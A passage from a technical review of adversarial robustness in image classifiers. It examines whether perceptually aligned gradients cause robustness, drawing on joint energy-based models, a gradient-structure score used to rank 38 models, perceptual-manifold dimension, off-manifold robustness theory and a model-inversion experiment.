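The network trained at radius 0.1 does badly here against an attack 20 times as large as those in its training. It would presumably do much better against perturbations of size 0.1. Aggarwal and colleagues' networks may likewise be robust over very short distances, so they aren't a clear case of alignment without robustness. Still, they suggest that a recognisable gradient doesn't reliably indicate robust accuracy at a standard radius. At the other extreme, Srinivas and colleagues report that excessively robust networks lose their alignment.

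### Classifiers that also model images

A joint energy-based model (JEM), introduced in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, is a classifier trained to generate images as well as label them. It uses the same logits for both tasks. Softmax turns them into class probabilities as usual, and they also define a joint density over images and classes:

p(x, k) = exp(zₖ(x)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the total probability one, so in a perfect JEM each logit gradient is the score of its class. Srinivas and colleagues judge perceptual alignment by this standard. Adding the same arbitrary function to every logit now affects the training loss, because it changes the density.

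Training maximises log p(y | x) + log p(x). The first term is the ordinary classification objective. For the second, the network generates images by taking about 20 noisy gradient steps from random noise or from an earlier generated image. The update then raises the density at real images and lowers it at generated images. This resembles adversarial training because the network learns from images made with its own gradients, but these images don't start as photographs.

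The objective doesn't guarantee robustness. Take a fragile classifier with probabilities p(k | x) and a perfect model q(x) of the density of images, and set

zₖ(x) = log p(k | x) + log q(x)

The resulting JEM has exactly the density q and the fragile classifier's predictions. If a trained JEM is robust, this must be because one network learns both tasks with the same weights. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) studies how closely networks match human perception, and uses JEMs because both tasks shape a single representation.

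The original paper tested JEM on 300 CIFAR-10 images, using PGD with 40 steps and 20 restarts. JEM was more robust than an ordinary network but less robust than adversarially trained ones at many perturbation radii. Two black-box attacks were less effective than PGD, which is some evidence against gradient masking. Robustness improved when the network first moved each input a few sampling steps towards higher density, even though the attacker could differentiate through those steps.

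*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later tested JEM and its successors with AutoAttack at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. The last column gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones using another network's features. A lower FID is better.

| Network | Adversarial training | Clean images | AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
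| JEM | No | 92.90% | 4.28% | 38.40 |
| JEM++ | No | 93.73% | 41.06% | 37.12 |
| SADA-JEM | No | 96.03% | 29.63% | 17.38 |
| JEAT | Yes | 85.16% | 28.43% | 38.24 |
| EB-JDAT, based on JEM++ | Yes | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 |
| EB-JDAT, based on SADA-JEM | Yes | 90.39% | 66.30% | 27.42 |

The quality of the generated images is a poor predictor of robustness here. JEM and JEM++ have almost the same FID but differ by 37 points under attack, and SADA-JEM generates the best images without being the most robust.

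If the JEM++ figure is right, joint training can produce substantial robustness without attacked images, well above the 23.97% that Ganz and colleagues reached with score-based gradients on a smaller network. But robustness measurements for this family of models are inconsistent. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022) introduced SADA-JEM and found it about as robust as JEM under PGD, whereas Jiang and colleagues measured 43.64% for SADA-JEM and 7.28% for JEM. SADA-JEM's accuracy also fell by 14 points between PGD and AutoAttack, compared with at most 8.3 points for the nine rival adversarial training methods in the same paper. SADA-JEM's gradients may therefore have made PGD less effective.

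SADA-JEM's robustness also depends on how many sampling steps training uses. More steps raised clean accuracy slightly but significantly reduced robustness. They also made the generated images worse, with FID rising from 9.41 at 5 steps to 13.1 at 20. The suggested explanation is that longer sampling produces images closer to real ones, so lowering the density at the generated images makes the density change sharply near real images. If so, the robustness comes from the density being smooth near real images, and the same smoothness may also produce good generated images.

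The most robust successors use adversarial training. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) added it to improve stability, robustness and generation together. Jiang and colleagues tested their own method, EB-JDAT, by removing its three terms one at a time. With only the adversarial classification term, robust accuracy was 62.96% and FID was 173.53. Adding a term that models attacked images changed these to 64.69% and 42.57. Adding the term for the density of clean images gave 64.61% and 39.67. The network became much better at generating images, while its robust accuracy rose by less than two points.

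The 62.96% is surprising because the best of the nine rival methods reached only 55.52% on the same architecture. Most of EB-JDAT's lead was therefore present before any generative term was added. An independent test would help explain that lead. The paper's introduction gives a higher AutoAttack figure, 68.76%, but its table lists that number as a 20-step PGD result.

Jiang and colleagues explain robustness by how much an attack changes an image's energy, which is low where the modelled density is high. Across six networks, robustness rose as the average change fell, from 10.18 for ordinary training to 0.89 for EB-JDAT. However, the energy is computed from the logits, so a small change mostly means that attacks barely move the logits, which is close to the definition of robustness.

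JEM comes closest to having alignment without robustness. In the original paper, the experimenters altered random noise until each network classified it as a car with over 90% confidence. The ordinary network's images were unstructured noise, the adversarially trained network's had unrealistic shapes, and JEM's had recognisable features of cars. This comparison covers a single class and favours JEM, since generating images from noise is part of its training. Yet JEM's accuracy under AutoAttack was only 4.28%. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) lists robustness among the reported benefits of joint training, but for the original JEM at this radius the benefit is small.

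### Ranking 38 models by gradient structure

Wang and colleagues carried out the broadest comparison. Their score, Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), measures whether a network's loss gradient has edges in the same places as the image:

1. Compute the loss gradient at an image, using the network's own prediction as the label.
2. Keep only the signs of the gradient's values, usually after dropping the smallest values, and turn them into a grey picture.
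3. Smooth this picture and a grey copy of the image, then mark the sharpest edges in each.
4. Measure how well the two edge maps match, and average over ten images.

The images were random photographs of faces or scenes, unrelated to the models' tasks. The 38 models fall into four groups: image classifiers tested against L2 attacks, image classifiers tested against L-infinity attacks, vision-language models that classify an image by comparing it with text, and larger models that answer questions about images. Within each group, Wang and colleagues measured the percentage of model pairs that SGA ranked in the same order as 50-step PGD, where guessing would give 50%.

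They also shuffled the locations of the gradient's values, which destroys the spatial pattern but keeps the values themselves.

| Group | Faces | Scenes | Faces, shuffled | Scenes, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 classifiers, L2 | 96.9% | 95.8% | 88.8% | 69.1% |
| 14 classifiers, L-infinity | 86.5% | 87.5% | 79.6% | 76.8% |
| 7 vision-language classifiers | 80.1% | 76.9% | 56.5% | 38.5% |
| 5 question-answering models | 76.2% | 69.9% | 33.5% | 53.9% |

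Average agreement was 83.7%, and shuffling reduced it to 62.1%. Over the three groups that classify images, SGA averaged 87% and the first-order distance formula averaged 79%. Unfamiliar images may degrade the formula more than SGA because the formula depends on the logit gap, which means little when no class fits the image.

The shuffling test supports a role for spatial structure, but less so in the two groups of ordinary image classifiers. In those groups, shuffled gradients still ordered about 79% of pairs correctly, compared with 92% for intact gradients. Wang and colleagues accept that spatial structure isn't the only source of the ranking. Gradient length might be another, since some versions of the score drop values below a fixed size, which leaves fewer values when the gradient is short.

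The score has 4,608 versions, which differ in how they drop values, smooth and compare edges. The main results use whichever version spreads the models' scores furthest apart, so the choice doesn't depend on knowing how robust the models are. Choosing the version that best matches the models' true robustness ranking raises agreement to 97.8%, but that is easy to achieve with thousands of versions to choose from and, in the smallest group, only ten pairs of models to order.

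A ranking like this can't show that alignment causes robustness. All but three of the 38 models use adversarially trained networks, and adversarial training affects both properties. The L2 group contains one ordinary network and three architectures, each trained at four radii, and a larger training radius always goes with higher robust accuracy. Ranking these networks by training radius alone, and guessing when radii are equal, would put about 72 of the 78 pairs (92%) in the right order. Much of SGA's success in this group could therefore reflect how strongly each network was adversarially trained. The study includes no networks trained for alignment on unattacked images. Wang and colleagues say that a general theoretical connection "remains an open challenge".

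A correlation within one family of models can also fail outside it. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* gives an example from privacy research. A formula based on clean and adversarial accuracy had predicted how well attackers could reconstruct training images from models with three types of defence, with a fit of 0.952 (1 is perfect). On a wider range of training methods, the same formula's fit was 0.317, but it rose to 0.740 with stronger attacks and a different way of judging the reconstructions.

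The vision transformer TeCoA4 is a persistent exception to the link between SGA and robustness. It was the most robust of the seven vision-language classifiers under PGD, but SGA usually ranked it fifth. If it were also fifth in robustness, agreement between SGA and robustness on faces would rise from 80.1% to 97.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that attacks and gradient structure may capture different aspects of robustness. They also found that transformers of this kind tend to have patchy gradients, so a simpler possibility is that SGA suits some architectures better than others.

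### Whether a model could be trained to score well

Wang and colleagues propose using SGA to audit models and screen competition entries, which would give developers a reason to raise their models' scores. They argue that developers could raise them only by changing the models' gradients, and that earlier work suggests better alignment may also improve robustness. In the earlier experiment with edge targets, three networks ranked in the same order by robustness as by how well their loss gradients matched image edges. SGA might therefore correctly rank a network trained honestly for alignment, but nobody has shown this.

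A developer could also raise the score without making the model any more robust. Suppose every logit is multiplied by the same positive factor, which varies slightly from image to image:

s(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin(m‖x − ½‖²/2)

Here ½ stands for a uniform mid-grey picture. The highest logit stays the highest, so every prediction is unchanged and the classifier is exactly as robust as before. But the loss gradient gains a term proportional to

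m cos(m‖x − ½‖²/2) (x − ½)

For large m, this term dominates at almost every image. The gradient then looks like the photograph or its negative, and its signs change at the boundaries between light and dark areas. SGA would detect edges at those boundaries, and they would match many of the edges in the image. Unlike adding the same function to every logit, this trick changes the loss gradient. Attacks that don't use gradients would reveal it, as would comparing gradients at neighbouring points.

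### Images that robust networks classify confidently

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images to which a network gives a class a probability above 90%, including images that no camera would produce. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient of the class's log-probability until the probability exceeds 90%.

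They then estimate how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio:

d = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

where the λⱼ are the variances along the samples' principal directions. If the variance is equal in all directions, d is the total number of directions. If it lies in a single direction, d is 1. Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class have a value of about 10. For an ordinary network's perceptual manifold, it is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072.

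Across 18 networks, this dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues argue that high dimension causes fragility, because a set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every image. In their simplified model, the part of the squared distance outside the set's own directions averages (3,072 − d)/6, where d is the set's dimension. That average is about 510 when d is 10 and 2 when d is 3,060.

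A classifier can still be robust when the images it confidently assigns to a class have high dimension. For a two-class linear classifier, these images fill half of the space and so vary in every direction, yet the classifier can be very robust if the classes are far apart. Part of the correlation also comes from the sampling method. If a small change to the noise makes a network confident, the samples are still almost pure noise and vary in nearly every direction. A high participation ratio therefore partly reflects how strongly small changes affect the network.

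Salvatore and colleagues also compared the main directions in which natural images vary, taking enough to cover 90% of the variance, with the same number of main directions from the perceptual manifold. Their alignment score, the average cosine of the angles between the two sets, was at chance level for ordinary networks and only slightly above chance for the most robust ones.

This doesn't contradict the finding that robust networks have perceptually aligned gradients, because the two measures capture different things. Gradient alignment usually describes how a network responds to small changes to a photograph. The manifold score describes the variation among images reached by long paths from noise, and some of that variation is left over from the noise. It also compares the samples with the directions in which photographs vary most, such as overall brightness. These directions may have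 little to do with class, so a classifier that correctly ignored brightness would score lower.

The samples a network's gradients produce from noise are a poor guide to how well it resists attacks on photographs. A network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced some recognisable horses, dogs and deer, the classes with the lowest dimensions. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy produced none, while JEM, with 4.28%, produced recognisable car features at the same confidence threshold.

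## Cause, consequence or shared effect

Ganz and colleagues supervised only the direction of a classifier's gradients, on unattacked images, and the classifier became much more robust. To conclude from this that perceptual alignment causes robustness, one has to accept four premises:

1. The training made the gradients more perceptually aligned.
2. It changed nothing else that affects robustness.
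3. The target gradients didn't come from a source that was itself robust.
4. The measured robustness is real, and not a failure of the attacks.

### How well the premises hold

The robustness is probably real, because the main results were measured with AutoAttack, the test that revealed JARN's weakness. A tailored attack might lower the figures but is unlikely to reduce 55% to zero.

The training also seems to have aligned the gradients. On STL and with the vision transformer, Ganz and colleagues judged the gradients of their SBG networks to be better aligned than those of adversarially trained networks, and the SBG networks were also more robust. They take this as further evidence for a two-way link. However, these are the settings where adversarial training worked poorly, with clean accuracies between 55% and 73%. A network that has barely learned to recognize its classes will probably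 have both uninformative gradients and low robust accuracy.

It also matters which gradients became aligned. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* argues that nobody can manipulate a robust classifier's gradients arbitrarily, because adversarial training uses an attack that depends on them. This argument applies at most to the loss gradient, since adding the same input-dependent function to every logit changes every logit gradient but leaves the loss unchanged. Score-based targets avoid most of this problem.

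It is less clear whether the targets were free of robustness. In their workshop paper, Ganz and colleagues explain why a robust teacher would make the experiment circular. By learning the labels and the teacher's gradients, the student copies the teacher's outputs at the training images and how those outputs change nearby. It therefore approximates the teacher to first order around each image, so its robustness could simply come from the teacher.

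They still ran this version, as an upper bound. With gradients from a teacher adversarially trained against L2 attacks, a ResNet-18 had 65.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at an L2 radius of 0.5. With class-mean targets, it had 50.62%. Most of the effect therefore doesn't require an adversarially trained teacher, but a source of target gradients can be robust without adversarial training.

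The premise that nothing else changed is the hardest to accept. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared published ImageNet networks and found that the average L1 norm of the loss gradient was 3,892 for an ordinary Swin Transformer and 37.42 for an adversarially trained one. Within the robust network, it was 10.96 on images where a PGD attack failed and 75.90 on those where it succeeded. Since robust networks usually have such small gradient norms, alignment training may well have reduced the norm too, but Ganz and colleagues don't report it.

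### Shorter and smoother gradients as side effects

As the linear example showed, a gradient gets shorter when its cosine with the target rises while its component along the target stays the same. If the cosine of the gap gradient rises from 0.05 to 0.5 in this way, the gradient becomes ten times shorter and, with the same logit gap, the first-order distance to the decision boundary becomes ten times larger.

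The network could also raise the cosine by enlarging the gradient's component along the target. This would make the gradient longer, and the effect on robustness would depend on how much the logit gap grew.

Alignment could still cause robustness if it also shortens gradients, because shortening them may be how it works. Anything that makes a nearly linear network more robust has to raise the ratio of the logit gap to the length of the gap's gradient. But the claim that *perceptual* alignment is the cause would fail if training with target gradients that mean nothing to people shortened the gradients just as much.

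Alignment training might also smooth the network. The simple targets rₖ − x, which point from an image to a class representative, change only as much as the image does. If the gradient followed such a target over a whole region, the network would have low curvature there. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it constrains the gradient only at the training images and their cropped or mirrored versions. But losses on gradients can strongly affect properties they don't directly measure. For example, in the experiments of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, penalizing only the length of the gradients also made them resemble the input images.

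### What score-based targets may pass on

Score-based targets come from a diffusion model applied to noisy images, and the noise alone can provide robustness. Let Dₖ(x) be the average of all clean images of class k that could have produced x after adding noise of standard deviation σ, weighted by how likely each is. The score for class k is then (Dₖ(x) − x)/σ². Subtracting the scores for two classes gives the gradient of their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities:

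∇ₓ log [pₜ(i | x) / pₜ(j | x)] = (Dᵢ(x) − Dⱼ(x)) / σ²

If no two clean images are more than R apart, the length of this gradient is at most R/σ². An image whose log-odds of class i over class j are m is therefore at least mσ²/R from the boundary between the two classes. With R = 20, σ = 1 and m = 10, that distance is 0.5, the usual L2 radius for CIFAR-10. The bound holds at every image, natural or not, and would hold even if the classes consisted of random patterns.

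So the ideal classifier behind these targets is a robust teacher, even though nobody trained it on attacks, and the workshop paper's warning about circularity also applies to it. The student may be less robust than this teacher, because the cosine loss copies only the directions of the teacher's gradients. The same mechanism may operate in the smoothed classifiers of Kaur and colleagues.

Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the one-image targets involve no diffusion model and still made ResNet-18 much more robust to L2 attacks. But these targets also come from a robust source, the nearest-representative classifier described earlier.

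The diffusion model could also help by providing a much more detailed training signal. Ordinary training supplies one label per CIFAR-10 image, while SBG also supplies ten target pictures of 3,072 values each, which contain what the diffusion model has learned about how classes differ, such as frogs and horses. The diffusion model added no new photographs, because Ganz and colleagues trained it on the same data set as the classifier. The more detailed signal might explain the transformer's higher clean accuracy with SBG, but not why the simpler targets also worked.

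### Off-manifold robustness as a common source

Natural photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. Researchers describe this part as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Some small changes to a photograph, such as a slight turn of the subject's head, keep it on the surface, but most, such as added static, move it off.

Kim and colleagues used this picture in 2019 to explain why adversarial training produces recognisable gradients. They attacked networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, then passed each attacked image through a generative model that could reproduce only fairly natural images. They used the distance between the attacked image and its reproduction to estimate how far the attack had moved the image off the manifold. Attacked images stayed closer to the manifold when the network was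 adversarially trained than when it was trained ordinarily, and closer still when the adversarial training used stronger attacks.

One conjecture is that adversarial training removes the decision boundary's tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary. Because the loss gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, removing the tilt turns the gradient towards directions in which the data do vary. A small experiment with two overlapping clouds of points showed this effect.

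Srinivas and colleagues turned the idea into a theorem. Take one output f of a classifier, such as the probability of a class, and let g be its gradient at an image x. Split g into g_on, which lies along the manifold, and g_off, which is perpendicular to it. The off-manifold share of the gradient is

ρ = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

and a small ρ means that the gradient is aligned with the manifold. Now add random Gaussian noise u to the image, and let u_off be the part of the noise that leads off the manifold. As the noise becomes very small,

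ρ = average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))²

The right side measures how much of the classifier's sensitivity to noise comes from off-manifold changes. For tiny noise u, f changes by g · u, whose average square is σ²‖g‖². Using only the off-manifold part of the noise gives σ²‖g_off‖², and dividing this by the first quantity gives ρ.

Srinivas and colleagues call a classifier with a small ρ *relatively* off-manifold robust. Because ρ is a ratio, it doesn't limit the total sensitivity. Suppose one classifier has an on-manifold gradient of length 10 and an off-manifold gradient of length 1, while another has lengths 0.1 and 1. The first has a ρ of about 0.01 and the second about 0.99. But if these are gradients of the logit gap, and the gap is 1 for both, the first-order distance to the boundary is about 0.1 for the first classifier and almost 1 for the second, so the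 well-aligned classifier can be attacked with a perturbation about a tenth as large.

Lying along the manifold also isn't the same as looking meaningful. Brightening a whole photograph keeps it natural but has nothing to do with whether it shows a cat. Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish the signal, the parts of an image that carry information about the class, from the distractor, such as a background that is independent of the class. For the best possible classifier, the gradient is

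∇ₓ log p(y | x) = ∇ₓ log p(x | y) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ₓ log p(x | j)

The distractor contributes the same amount to every class's score, so it cancels out and only the signal remains. The paper hypothesises that gradients are perceptually aligned exactly when they lie along the signal. This is a claim about human perception that the theorem doesn't establish.

### Why a length penalty removes off-manifold sensitivity first

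A penalty on the gradient's length treats all directions alike, so it isn't obvious why it should favour the manifold. The reason is that training combines it with a classification loss. Since the on-manifold and off-manifold parts are perpendicular, the penalty splits into two:

λ‖g‖² = λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖²

Reducing the on-manifold part raises the classification loss because it makes the training images harder to tell apart, but reducing the off-manifold part barely raises the loss because the training images hardly vary in those directions.

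For example, in linear regression with uncorrelated inputs, a squared penalty on the weights shrinks each weight to a fraction v/(v + λ) of its unpenalised value, where v is the variance of the data in that weight's direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. The table uses a variance of 1 along the manifold and 0.01 off it.

| Penalty λ | On-manifold weight kept | Off-manifold weight kept |
|---|---|---|
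| 0.001 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 9% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.1% |

A moderate penalty removes most of the off-manifold sensitivity and keeps most of the sensitivity the classifier needs, but a very strong penalty removes both. Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous version of this argument for deep networks, so they tested it experimentally.

### Three regimes on CIFAR-10

They trained ResNet-18 classifiers with a length penalty, randomized smoothing or adversarial training, each at many strengths and with ten random seeds. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to estimate 128 on-manifold directions at each image. Then they added random noise along or off these directions and measured how much each classifier's output changed.

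The curves had a similar shape for all three methods, and Srinivas and colleagues divide them into three regimes:

- **Weak robustness:** the networks are accurate, but noise off the manifold changes their output more than noise along it. Their gradients aren't perceptually aligned.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness:** off-manifold sensitivity has fallen below on-manifold sensitivity, which has stayed roughly constant. The networks are still accurate, and their gradients most resemble the score estimated by a diffusion model.
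- **Excessive robustness:** on-manifold sensitivity falls too, accuracy drops steeply, and the gradients become less like the score again.

The middle regime is named after the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best one possible given the true distribution of images. Networks adversarially trained on ImageNet images at 64 × 64 pixels also lost accuracy and alignment when the training was too strong.

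This supports the idea that several kinds of robust training produce alignment in the same way. It also contradicts Ganz and colleagues' remark that the length penalties in earlier work don't produce perceptually aligned gradients.

However, the regression example doesn't predict the decline in alignment under excessive robustness. At λ = 10, the off-manifold weight is even smaller relative to the on-manifold weight than at λ = 0.1, so ρ should keep falling. Strong penalties may preserve the directions in which photographs vary most, such as overall brightness, and suppress the finer ones that distinguish classes. The gradient would then stay on the manifold but no longer follow the signal.

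The link to the theorem is also weaker because the curves compare noise of the same size in both sets of directions, although CIFAR-10 has 2,944 off-manifold directions and only 128 on-manifold ones. When the two kinds of noise have equal effects, ρ is still 2,944/3,072, or about 96%. A network can therefore enter the middle regime while nearly all of its squared gradient length is in off-manifold directions.

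The other problem is with the gradients they compared with the score. For the main CIFAR-10 curves, Srinivas and colleagues summed the logit gradients of all ten classes. That sum is ten times the gradient of the average logit, which can be changed without changing any prediction by adding the same function of the input to every logit. They report that the results looked the same when they used the predicted class's logit gradient. That gradient contains information about the class, but adding a shared function changes it too.

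Srinivas and colleagues avoided having to estimate a manifold by using a known distractor. They placed a letter "A" above or below each handwritten digit and added noise to either the digit or the letter. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and an adversarially trained one was much less sensitive. All these experiments used random noise, though, and a network that tolerates random noise can still be vulnerable to an attack.

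### What the theorem implies for cause and effect

For tiny perturbations, alignment with the manifold and relative off-manifold robustness are the same property, so neither can cause the other. The causal question is how each relates to adversarial robustness, which depends on the classifier's total sensitivity and its response to perturbations of a fixed size.

The account explains well why robustness leads to alignment. Robust training has to reduce the network's sensitivity, and removing off-manifold sensitivity reduces accuracy the least. The remaining gradient lies closer to the manifold and looks more meaningful. The account predicts alignment only for moderate robustness, which fits the experiments.

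The reverse direction, from alignment to robustness, needs more assumptions. Training for alignment lowers ρ, but it makes the network robust only if on-manifold sensitivity doesn't rise as well and the change holds throughout the ball of allowed perturbations. The gain is also limited, because an attacker can still use the on-manifold part of the gradient once the off-manifold part is gone, and removing the on-manifold part reduces accuracy.

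If these assumptions hold, the account explains why the experiments of Ganz and colleagues worked without giving perception a special role. Any targets that suppressed off-manifold sensitivity would help, including targets along natural changes unrelated to the class. Ganz and colleagues explain their two-dimensional result in a similar way. They write in the workshop paper that the trained network no longer has misclassified areas right beside the data line, so attacks tend to follow the line. In that explanation, the position of the boundary determines which way the gradients point.

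### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Smooth but meaningless targets would be the most informative control. Besides assigning representatives to the wrong classes, one could replace them with pictures of random coloured blobs, keep the same loss, and choose its weight so that clean accuracy matches that of a network trained with real targets. Targets that follow natural changes that don't affect the class, such as different lighting, would test the manifold account separately. They should improve robustness if leaving the manifold is the problem, but not if the gradients have to show what people associate with the class.

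Noack and colleagues' shuffled targets are the closest existing control. Their results are evidence against length alone as the explanation. But shuffling removes both smoothness and meaning, and the intact targets came from a robust teacher. Ganz and colleagues report no comparison with random or scrambled targets.

A second approach is to compare an aligned network with one trained using only a penalty on gradient length, tuned so that both have the same clean accuracy and the same ratio of logit gap to gap-gradient length. By the first-order formula, the two should then be about equally robust. If the aligned network were more robust, its loss would probably be less curved, and one could repeat the comparison with matched curvature. Equal robustness would mean that alignment adds nothing beyond shorter gradients, but alignment might still be what shortened them.

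Taking the target gradients from a non-robust model would address the worry about copied robustness. The original JEM is a candidate because it generated recognisable features but had almost no robustness under AutoAttack. If a student trained on JEM's gradients became much more robust than JEM, that robustness couldn't simply have come from its teacher. A negative result would be less conclusive, because JEM's gradients at ordinary photographs may not be well aligned.

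### Alignment training for model inversion

The 2025 experiment by Peng and colleagues on model inversion (reconstructing private training images) comes close to testing the manifold account. They aligned gradients with directions of natural variation, which contain no information about the classes.

They fine-tuned a face-recognition network on about 2,700 photographs of 100 people. For each image, Stable Diffusion's decoder supplied 256 natural directions out of 12,288, so a random gradient would have an alignment score of about 0.14. The last column gives the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognised as the right person.

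| Network | Alignment score | Accuracy | Successful reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.175 | 96.53% | 77.92% |
| Aligned, A | 0.253 | 94.92% | 79.68% |
| Aligned, B | 0.339 | 93.75% | 80.76% |
| Aligned, C | 0.406 | 91.80% | 69.72% |

Reconstruction first became easier, then harder as the network lost accuracy. Peng and colleagues didn't measure adversarial robustness, so the experiment doesn't answer the main question, but the theorem suggests an effect to look for. If the on-manifold part of the gap gradient kept its length while the gradient's alignment rose from 0.175 to 0.406, the whole gradient would shrink by a factor of about 2.3. If the logit gap also stayed the same, the first-order distance to the boundary would grow by the same factor.

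However, their training loss doesn't align the gap gradient. To save computation, they aligned the sum of the logit gradients instead of averaging the alignments of the separate gradients. They justify this by claiming that the sum is never better aligned than the separate gradients are on average, which is false. Suppose two classes have logit gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), where the first number is the on-manifold part. Their sum is (2, 0), which is perfectly aligned, while each gradient separately scores only 0.71. The gap gradient is (0, 2), which lies entirely off the manifold.

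The loss can therefore reach its best value in a network whose predictions depend only on unnatural changes. As in the CIFAR-10 measurements, the sum reflects only the average logit, which has no effect on predictions. Accuracy dropped, so the training did change the predictions, but this doesn't show that it aligned their gradients.

A better test of robustness would be to align the gradients of the logit gaps instead, then run AutoAttack and report the lengths of those gradients. This would be feasible at this image size, where storing the natural directions for the 2,700 photographs took about 30 gigabytes. For images of 224 × 224 pixels, the matrix for each photograph would be roughly 150 times larger.
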